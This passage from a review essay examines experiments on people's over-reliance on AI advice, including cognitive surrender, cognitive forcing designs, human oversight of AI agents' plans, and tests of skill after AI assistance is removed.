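The 30-second limit in Study 2 made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make the 485 participants open the chat or follow wrong advice more often. It did increase the potential benefit of using the assistant. Under time pressure, people who used it at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with the 32.6% that people got right without it. People who used it once or never scored 34.0% under time pressure and 51.5% without a limit. Participants chose how much to use the assistant,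 so these groups may have differed in other ways too.

In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and were also slightly more willing to follow right advice, so some of them were telling good answers from bad rather than simply becoming suspicious of the assistant.

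But the bonus and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without AI, so each group's score with the assistant needs to be compared with its own score without it. When the assistant was wrong, the bonus group got 45.5% right, 19 points below their score without it. The other group got 30.7%, only 12 points below theirs. Over right and wrong advice combined, the bonus group did no better with the assistant (63.3%) than without it (64.2%), while the other group gained about seven points. To break even, the bonus group would need an assistant that is right about 53% of the time, and the other group one that is right about 31% of the time. These figures are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but they make sense, since people who are already good at a task need a better assistant to benefit from it.

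Study 3 combined the money and the feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. People may have checked more carefully because of the money, or they may have learned from the feedback that the assistant was often wrong.

### Who resisted the wrong advice

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. Among those who opened the chat in Study 1, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice compared with people of average trust, while those one standard deviation above average on a two-minute intelligence test had less than a quarter of the odds of average scorers. In Study 2, trust again predicted following the assistant, but intelligence did not.

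Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the first two studies, it did not reliably predict whether people who opened the chat followed the advice, although high scorers in Study 1 opened it less often. Across all three studies combined, people high in need for cognition or intelligence were somewhat less affected by whether the assistant was right.

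Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Trust in AI may have led them to follow its answers, but some may also have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

### Is surrender different from offloading?

Shaw and Nave present these results as evidence for their Tri-System Theory, which extends the account Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In that account, System 1 is quick and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They argue that it can support or replace the other two.

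In their account, people who offload hand over part of a problem but keep deliberating and fit the result into their own reasoning, while people who surrender stop deliberating. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives a calculator as an example of offloading, because it does the arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, he says, the AI makes the decision and the person mistakes it for their own.

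Surrender and offloading are different mental processes, but Shaw and Nave distinguished them by people's answers. They looked at the puzzles on which people had opened the chat and received wrong advice. They counted following the advice as surrender, rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading, and rejecting it but still answering wrongly as a "failed override". Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender, 19.7% offloading and 7.1% failed overrides.

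The scoring fits the definitions poorly. Someone who checks the AI's answer carefully but makes the same mistake and agrees with it counts as surrendering. Someone who ignores the answer and solves the puzzle alone counts as offloading, although they delegated nothing. Copying a wrong answer from a broken calculator would also count as surrendering, although using a calculator is the standard example of offloading. When the AI's advice is right, the scoring cannot distinguish surrender from offloading.

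The time limit shows how this can mislead. It reduced the share of offloading by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while failed overrides rose by about 8 points. Most of the drop therefore came from people who still rejected the wrong advice but didn't reach the right answer, perhaps because they had run out of time. Shaw and Nave, however, conclude that time pressure favoured surrender.

Shaw and Nave therefore infer minimal scrutiny from the final answers. Such inference is common, according to Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people deal with plausible but false AI output. They separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. A person can be sceptical without checking, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies they classify examined reliance,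 but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. They mention cognitive surrender as a hypothesis, but conclude that researchers have yet to show that people scrutinise answers from companies' and public bodies' chatbots less than they would scrutinise, for example, the results of an ordinary web search.

Other researchers have begun to use the distinction to explain their findings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, argues that calculators and search engines left the reasoning to students and so did not reduce what students retained, whereas generative AI lets students surrender the reasoning. This interpretation is reasonable, but a loss of learning can't confirm it without evidence of how the students were thinking. They might equally have learned less because they spent less time on the problems.

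A more direct test would record what people ask the AI for, how long they spend on its answer and whether they can explain the answer afterwards. It would also include AI errors both in small steps and in whole solutions. If people caught errors in a step they had delegated but missed errors in a complete answer, that would suggest offloading and surrender are different. "Surrender" is a useful name for following an AI closely, but the experiments haven't shown that it is a separate mental process.

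### Surrender or reasonable trust?

A person can follow an AI without checking because they have good reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the AI is better than the person. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave said that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

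In the same call, Nave identified two signatures of surrender: when the AI is wrong, people do worse than they would have done without it, and they are more confident. Reasonable trust can produce both. Suppose someone can solve 46 of 100 puzzles alone and has an assistant that is right on 95. If she copies every answer, she gets 95 right and has good reason to be more confident. She gets the other five wrong, although she would have solved about two of them alone. A researcher who looked only at those five would find that the AI had made her do worse.

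The assistant in the experiments was far less reliable than that, but participants didn't know this. Without its hidden instructions, GPT-4o would probably have solved most of the puzzles, and participants may have expected it to.

Shaw and Nave also took no answer before the chat, so some of the people who followed wrong advice may already have had the tempting answer in mind. For them, two apparently independent sources pointed the same way, which would make almost anyone more confident. (A first answer would not have settled why people switched, though. Someone who switches out of laziness and someone who switches because the AI is usually right leave the same record.)

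Two things suggest that reasonable trust isn't the whole explanation. First, the puzzles were easy to check, so people who cared about the answer could have caught errors with little effort. Second, the bonus group in Study 3 kept adopting most of the wrong answers they saw, despite regular feedback. The assistant was right half the time, so copying every answer would have given them a score of 50%, less than the 64% they could get alone. But they had only six puzzles in which to discover this.

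### When the AI is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used an AI that was nearly always wrong, to try to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for relying on it. In five experiments, 3,132 people took a six-question quiz about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They could consult the model, Step 3.5 Flash, which tended to make up the answers. They could also always decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave had not measured.

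In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically. Across the experiments, people without AI and with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The advice evidently replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have declined. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

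Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But whether it is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe about the tool, and participants received no sign that this model was worse than others they had used. Some of the experiments paid $0.10 for a right answer, took away $0.10 for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. Under those rules, people should answer if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants who had AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Their confidence was too high, but given that confidence, they were right to answer.

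The payments made people a little more careful. In the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, but people without AI declined 41% under the same rules. Since the advice was the same with and without payment, some of the original deference must have come from a lack of effort. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere.

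### Does trust respond to evidence?

If people follow an AI because they expect it to be right, they should follow it less once they learn that it isn't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this. Unlike Shaw and Nave, they recorded each person's answer and confidence before the advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's first answer.

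In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, students changed their answers 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 61% is surprising because, with only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since people can choose the opposite answer. But people had been very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

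A second experiment left out the feedback, and the assistant's record no longer made a reliable difference to how often people followed it. Across Jones and colleagues' work, people who got feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

These results support parts of both explanations. Reliance was high from the start and fell when people saw evidence of errors, as expected if they began with a general belief that AI is reliable. This also suggests that the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study, and not only the money, contributed to the result. But people were poor at judging whether a particular answer was correct. In the fifth discussion of the first experiment, the assistant was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%, not a reliable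 difference). True answers were more persuasive only when people had been confident in their first answer. As in Shaw and Nave's studies, people high in need for cognition resisted best.

People also followed the language model more often (83% of the time) than they followed another person (65%). This gives some support to the idea that AI is a special kind of adviser. Shaw and Nave's experiments could not test that idea because they compared AI help only with no help.

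The assistant in these experiments was trying to persuade people, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't doing when it makes a mistake. The questions were also hard. People got about half of them right on their own, so checking an answer would have taken much more than one addition. But people often consult an AI about things they don't know, and Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, ambiguous or absent. A programmer finds out within seconds if the assistant's code doesn't run, but someone who takes its advice about a career may wait years to see the outcome, and even then other causes could explain it.

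## Experiments comparing active and passive oversight

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could check the AI's answers but did not have to. Other researchers have changed the person's role to test whether people catch more errors when they must form their own judgement.

Interest in the person's role began with aircraft and control rooms. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying specialists' rules. Some people worked by hand. For others, the system only gave advice, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person vetoed its choice, or did everything itself. Then the system failed and people had to carry on alone.

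Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness, meaning noticing what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause of low awareness was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Operators may also have stopped paying attention, or automation may have changed the feedback they received.

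The veto arrangement is passive oversight, whereas asking for consent is meant to be more active. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used a stricter definition, counting anyone who merely accepts or rejects a computer's actions as a "passive information processor". By that definition, much of what companies now call keeping a human in the loop is passive.

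In one experiment, thirty students cleared coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They could not clear every box, so they had to plan. The ten versions of the task differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the display, generated plans, chose between them and carried them out. In half of the trials, the automation stopped three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to work by hand.

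While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and choosing and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer came up with plans together. A later paper by the same researchers, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that the benefit of having the computer carry out the plan disappeared when the system failed. Students who had taken no part in carrying it out recovered worse. But students were more aware of the situation, and less burdened, when the computer did the choosing. A bigger part in the decision therefore didn't simply mean more awareness. (Thirty students is a small sample for ten versions, so the exact ranking is uncertain.)

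The more a system does for people, the worse they cope when it stops. Onnasch and colleagues later called this general pattern the lumberjack effect because "the higher they are, the further they fall", according to the review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

AI advice, such as a diagnosis or a draft, is usually easier to oversee than a moving display because it stays on the screen while the person thinks, but it is difficult to get people to think about it. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. This approach is known as cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted it to AI advice.

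The 199 participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the key ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. In one, participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, a delay meant to give them time to form their own idea. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately, and one also added a note when the AI was unsure. Each participant used two designs, chosen at random.

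| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (0.36 standard deviations), a fairly small effect. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, forcing made no reliable difference to accuracy.

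The reason seems to be that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. Assuming the AI was right on 75% of questions, a rough estimate from the table is that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing thus lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The true threshold could be quite different, because the averages are rounded and the 5-point loss may be partly chance. But for any AI that is usually right, even a small loss on its correct answers can cancel a large gain on its mistakes, so forcing makes more sense where mistakes are unusually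 serious.

Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three forcing designs, so they could not say which works best. Other evidence suggests that giving advice only on request is a weak safeguard. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to open the chat themselves, and once they had, they followed its wrong answers most of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues found little difference between people who asked for the AI's advice and people who saw it automatically. People who answer first at least have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

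The forcing designs placed a modest burden on participants. The 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions, which would matter a great deal to someone handling hundreds of cases a day. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, but no more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though neither difference was reliable. Stronger evidence of a conflict between liking and results comes from a correlation, in which people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong.

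Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants high in need for cognition chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. Low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which was not a reliable gain. But low scorers improved almost as much as high scorers at choosing the ingredient to remove (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29%), so the gap may be limited to the harder part of the task.

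Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What*, which classifies the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations uncritically.

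*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* proposes that people check an AI's answer when checking takes less effort than the alternatives and they have enough to gain. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than solving the task alone. On this account, forcing people to spend time on a question reduces the extra effort of thinking about it, because they have to spend the time anyway. But it won't help much if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

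Some designs change what the AI shows instead of when it shows it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, so that they would have to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. If so, people probably benefited more from the information than from the effort of working out what was missing.

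An AI can also point to a problem without recommending what to do about it. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and calling the police in a mental health crisis. Some received advice from a model biased towards calling the police when the person in crisis was African American or Muslim. Participants followed the bias when the model recommended an action, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

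### Reviewing an AI's plan

An AI agent often shows users a plan before carrying out a long task. Users can then correct misunderstandings before the agent has done much work, but they can also approve the plan after a glance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question meant to make people examine these plans.

In one experiment, 214 people worked on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Each task came with an AI's plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen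 if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People overlooked the planted errors least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the what-if questions. The difference was reliable but small (Cramér's V was 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but they showed only that it worked better than the what-if questions, which may have distracted people.

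Ghosh and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with their raw figures. In the model, the assumptions question reduces the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the control group, although the people given that question had the most accurate feedback in the raw figures. Feedback is also more accurate on the jobs with errors in the model, but less accurate on them in the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the model had actually predicted *inaccurate* feedback, in which case the assumptions question would have improved accuracy relative to the control. However, Ghosh and colleagues describe the outcome as accuracy, so the result is hard to use until someone resolves the conflict.

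The control group also reviewed the work actively, since everyone had to rate it twice and write feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The experiment therefore tested whether an extra question helps people who are already reviewing carefully, and it provides little evidence about people who can start an agent with one click.

The questions did not reliably increase the overall workload. People rated the two kinds of question as more helpful together than separately, but combining them did not reliably improve people's feedback. As with the meals, people's opinions of a design poorly predicted how well it worked.

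### When a better AI makes people less careful

If people check only when it seems worth the effort, improving the AI should make them check less, so a better AI can produce a worse result. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this drop in checking formally and tested the model on recruiters.

Suppose a recruiter uses an AI that is right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and careful reading lets her catch 60% of its mistakes. She corrects 12 mistakes and ends with 92 correct decisions. Her employer then buys an AI that is right about 90 of every 100. Careful reading would now correct only six mistakes, bringing her to 96 correct decisions. But if she thinks careful reading is worth the trouble only when it catches at least ten mistakes, she stops and ends with 90, two fewer than before. Her employer might still prefer this if the time she saves is worth more than correcting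 those six mistakes.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications. The economist Jason Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that they had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications. Dell'Acqua gave a random subset of the recruiters an AI's recommendations and varied their quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, spent less time on the applications, and more often just accepted the recommendation. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

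All the recruiters had to make the decision themselves, but this nominally active role didn't keep them attentive. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, that the recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The shorter times and copied recommendations support "lazy" and "careless", but only a test without the AI could show a loss of skill.

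Dell'Acqua's result fits a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. One would expect this if people often can't tell which of the AI's answers to override, because they would then be more likely to replace a better answer with a worse one. The losses were also mainly in tasks that involved a decision. In tasks where people had to create something, such as a text, pairs gained on average, but only about a tenth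 of the results came from such tasks and the gain could have been chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no reliable difference.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved language models like today's. The analysis compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone, which is a demanding standard because an employer often doesn't know in advance which that is. It also weights all kinds of mistakes equally, whereas a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy from a doctor and an AI together if the doctor catches the AI's most dangerous errors.

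### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it.
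- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent the harm.

In their view, the first three make someone morally responsible. A company therefore cannot fairly blame a person if it gave her a stop button that doesn't work or no way of knowing when to press it.

In most of these experiments, the person has causal power because they give the final answer. Ghosh and colleagues' participants could only send feedback, which would have little effect if the agent ignored it. A veto formally gives a person causal power, but may give very little in practice if the system acts before anyone can respond.

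Epistemic access is harder to supply. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but how much this helps depends on what they know. In the meal experiment, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions that the AI got wrong, so answering first would have given a useful warning on those questions about half the time. Waiting 30 seconds gives people time to think but no new knowledge. The question about a plan's assumptions directs people to where an error might be, and the flag for violence alerts them to a risk but leaves the decision to them.

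Forcing designs are mainly meant to help with self-control, by interrupting people before they accept an answer out of habit. But people can also start responding to the interruptions out of habit. Anthropic's testers, for example, became less likely to stop a dangerous command the more permission prompts they had seen. People may also have too much to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

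None of these designs gives overseers fitting intentions. The nearest thing is a bonus, such as the $3 that Buçinca and colleagues promised the best performer in each batch. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have lacked fitting intentions, self-control, or both. The distinction matters in an office because a recruiter who doesn't care whether the AI is right probably needs a different incentive, while one who can't concentrate on the two-hundredth application needs a break or a shorter list.

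Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone seems unlikely to be enough, since they also need the knowledge and time to act on it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions come from a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, but researchers could test them by removing one at a time.

### Roles compared, skills untested

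Very few of these studies randomly assigned people to active or passive oversight. Endsley and Kiris did, and Kaber and Endsley in effect did too, since their levels of automation determined whether the computer acted alone or waited for the person. The later experiments on AI advice varied how the advice was shown, but people always made the final decision. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI. None of these AI experiments compared having people answer before seeing the AI's answer with letting the AI's decision take effect unless someone objects. People increasingly use agents in the second way.

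The early automation studies also came closest to testing skill, because they made people do the task by hand after the system failed. But these tests came within minutes, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to do it, so they measured whether people had kept track of the situation.

The AI experiments measured accuracy and reliance while people had the AI. Buçinca and colleagues gave each person two randomly chosen designs, so some participants will have worked without AI straight after using a forcing design. Comparing their scores with those of people who had just used an ordinary design would have been a first, very short test of whether forcing helps people learn, but the analysis compares only the designs. Ghosh and colleagues asked people how confident they were in evaluating AI output, which is close to self-efficacy but concerns the ability to judge a draft rather than write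 one.

A direct test would randomly assign people to answer first, approve each output or only hold a veto, with the same AI making the same mistakes for everyone. The researchers would ask people before and after how capable they felt of doing the task alone, then test them without the AI some weeks later. If the role affected skill as much as forcing affected over-reliance in the meal experiment (0.36 standard deviations), they would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups. They would need to recruit more to allow for people who don't return for the later test.

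## Experiments that take the AI away

To find out how working with an AI affects what people can do alone, researchers can randomly choose who gets the AI, then take it away and give everyone the same test. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online.

### Fractions and reading

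In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, most of them longer than 5/6 − 1/3. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

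The AI group solved 57% of the three test problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only six of the 191 with AI (3%), because people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The control group therefore lost more of its weakest members. If everyone left out would have scored zero on the test, adding them back would bring the control group down to 54% and the AI group to 55%. That assumption is extreme, but since the exclusions could explain the gap, the first experiment can't show by itself that the AI did any harm.

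Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment. All 667 participants began with three easy fraction problems, and the researchers excluded those who solved none or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions that everyone had already seen. It disappeared before the test so that both groups lost something.

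The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, so the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. On a test of three problems, that is one fewer correct answer for every five or six people in the AI group. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.019) but small, at 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

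The participants had presumably learned fractions at school, so the practice problems were a refresher. The control group had just done 11 of them by hand and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong, while many of the AI users had missed that practice. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was a repeat from the practice set. The experiment therefore shows that people who skipped a refresher did slightly worse than people who took it. It doesn't show deskilling, which would require people to have become worse at fractions than they were before the experiment.

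The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question gave two short texts and asked, for example, how the second text's author would respond to the first. The 168 people with usable results answered five practice questions and then three test questions. The AI group got 76% of the test questions right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Five questions can hardly make an adult a better reader, so the gap probably arose because the control group had got used to the format or because the AI group was trying less hard.

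### Unable or unwilling?

Liu and colleagues argue that AI users lost persistence as well as practice. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of the gap in scores must come from skipping. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group 83%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 83% and 90%. By this rough calculation, skipping accounts for a third to a half of the gap in each experiment.

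The researchers treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But skipping still depends partly on ability, since someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who remembers. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they persisted, so some may have been reluctant to do by hand what a machine had been doing for them a minute earlier. They might behave differently in an exam or at work.

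Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce persistence. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work starts to feel slow. People who never struggle alone may also not learn what they are capable of, which would affect their self-efficacy. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

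At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Participants chose for themselves what to ask for, so these results don't establish that asking for hints protects skill.

The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%. That was 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked without AI, so the AI can't have caused the difference. More likely, people who choose not to use AI when it is available tend to be better at fractions or more willing to work at them. If so, the people who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers. The four groups had similar scores on the three easy fractions at the start, but so few easy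 problems are a poor measure of ability and an even poorer measure of diligence.

The same problem affects a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, while those who did not ask solved 3.86. The experiment varied the cost of the help at random, but participants decided whether to ask for it.

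### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin's 52 programmers had more to learn, because none of them had used the Trio library before. Both groups of 26 had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web, and one group also had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, although they knew a quiz would follow.

Both the paper and Anthropic's summary describe the gap between the quiz averages (50% with AI and 67% without) as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points.)

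The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in the second fraction experiment. But with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. In a pilot with 20 people, before the researchers added the hints about Python syntax, the estimate was 1.7.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, not a reliable difference. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The averages may understate the time AI saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished. Although those four did less of the work with Trio, the control group still scored higher on the quiz.

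Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
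| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

As Anthropic acknowledges, the table doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores, which makes it a weak basis for advice. The researchers formed the groups after the experiment, and causation may run the other way. Participants who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, perhaps because they found Trio confusing from the start and needed more help.

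Even if the patterns did cause the scores, the table would be weak evidence that an assistant improves learning. The people who asked only about concepts, and those who asked for explanations with the code, scored about the same as the control group. Only the two people in the fourth row did much better.

Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but their quiz scores were not noticeably different. This suggests that slowing people down is not enough to make them learn, although participants chose whether to type or paste, and differences between the two groups could explain the result.

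### An experiment in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. All the students had a short introductory text and access to the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on their screens, and about two-thirds of that half did.

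Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. Students who had been allowed to use AI got 63.0% right and the others got 56.3%, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. About a week later, 204 of the students answered ten new questions. Both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the students who had been allowed to use AI still scored 5.1 percentage points higher (54.6% compared with 49.5%), again a difference of 0.27 standard deviations.

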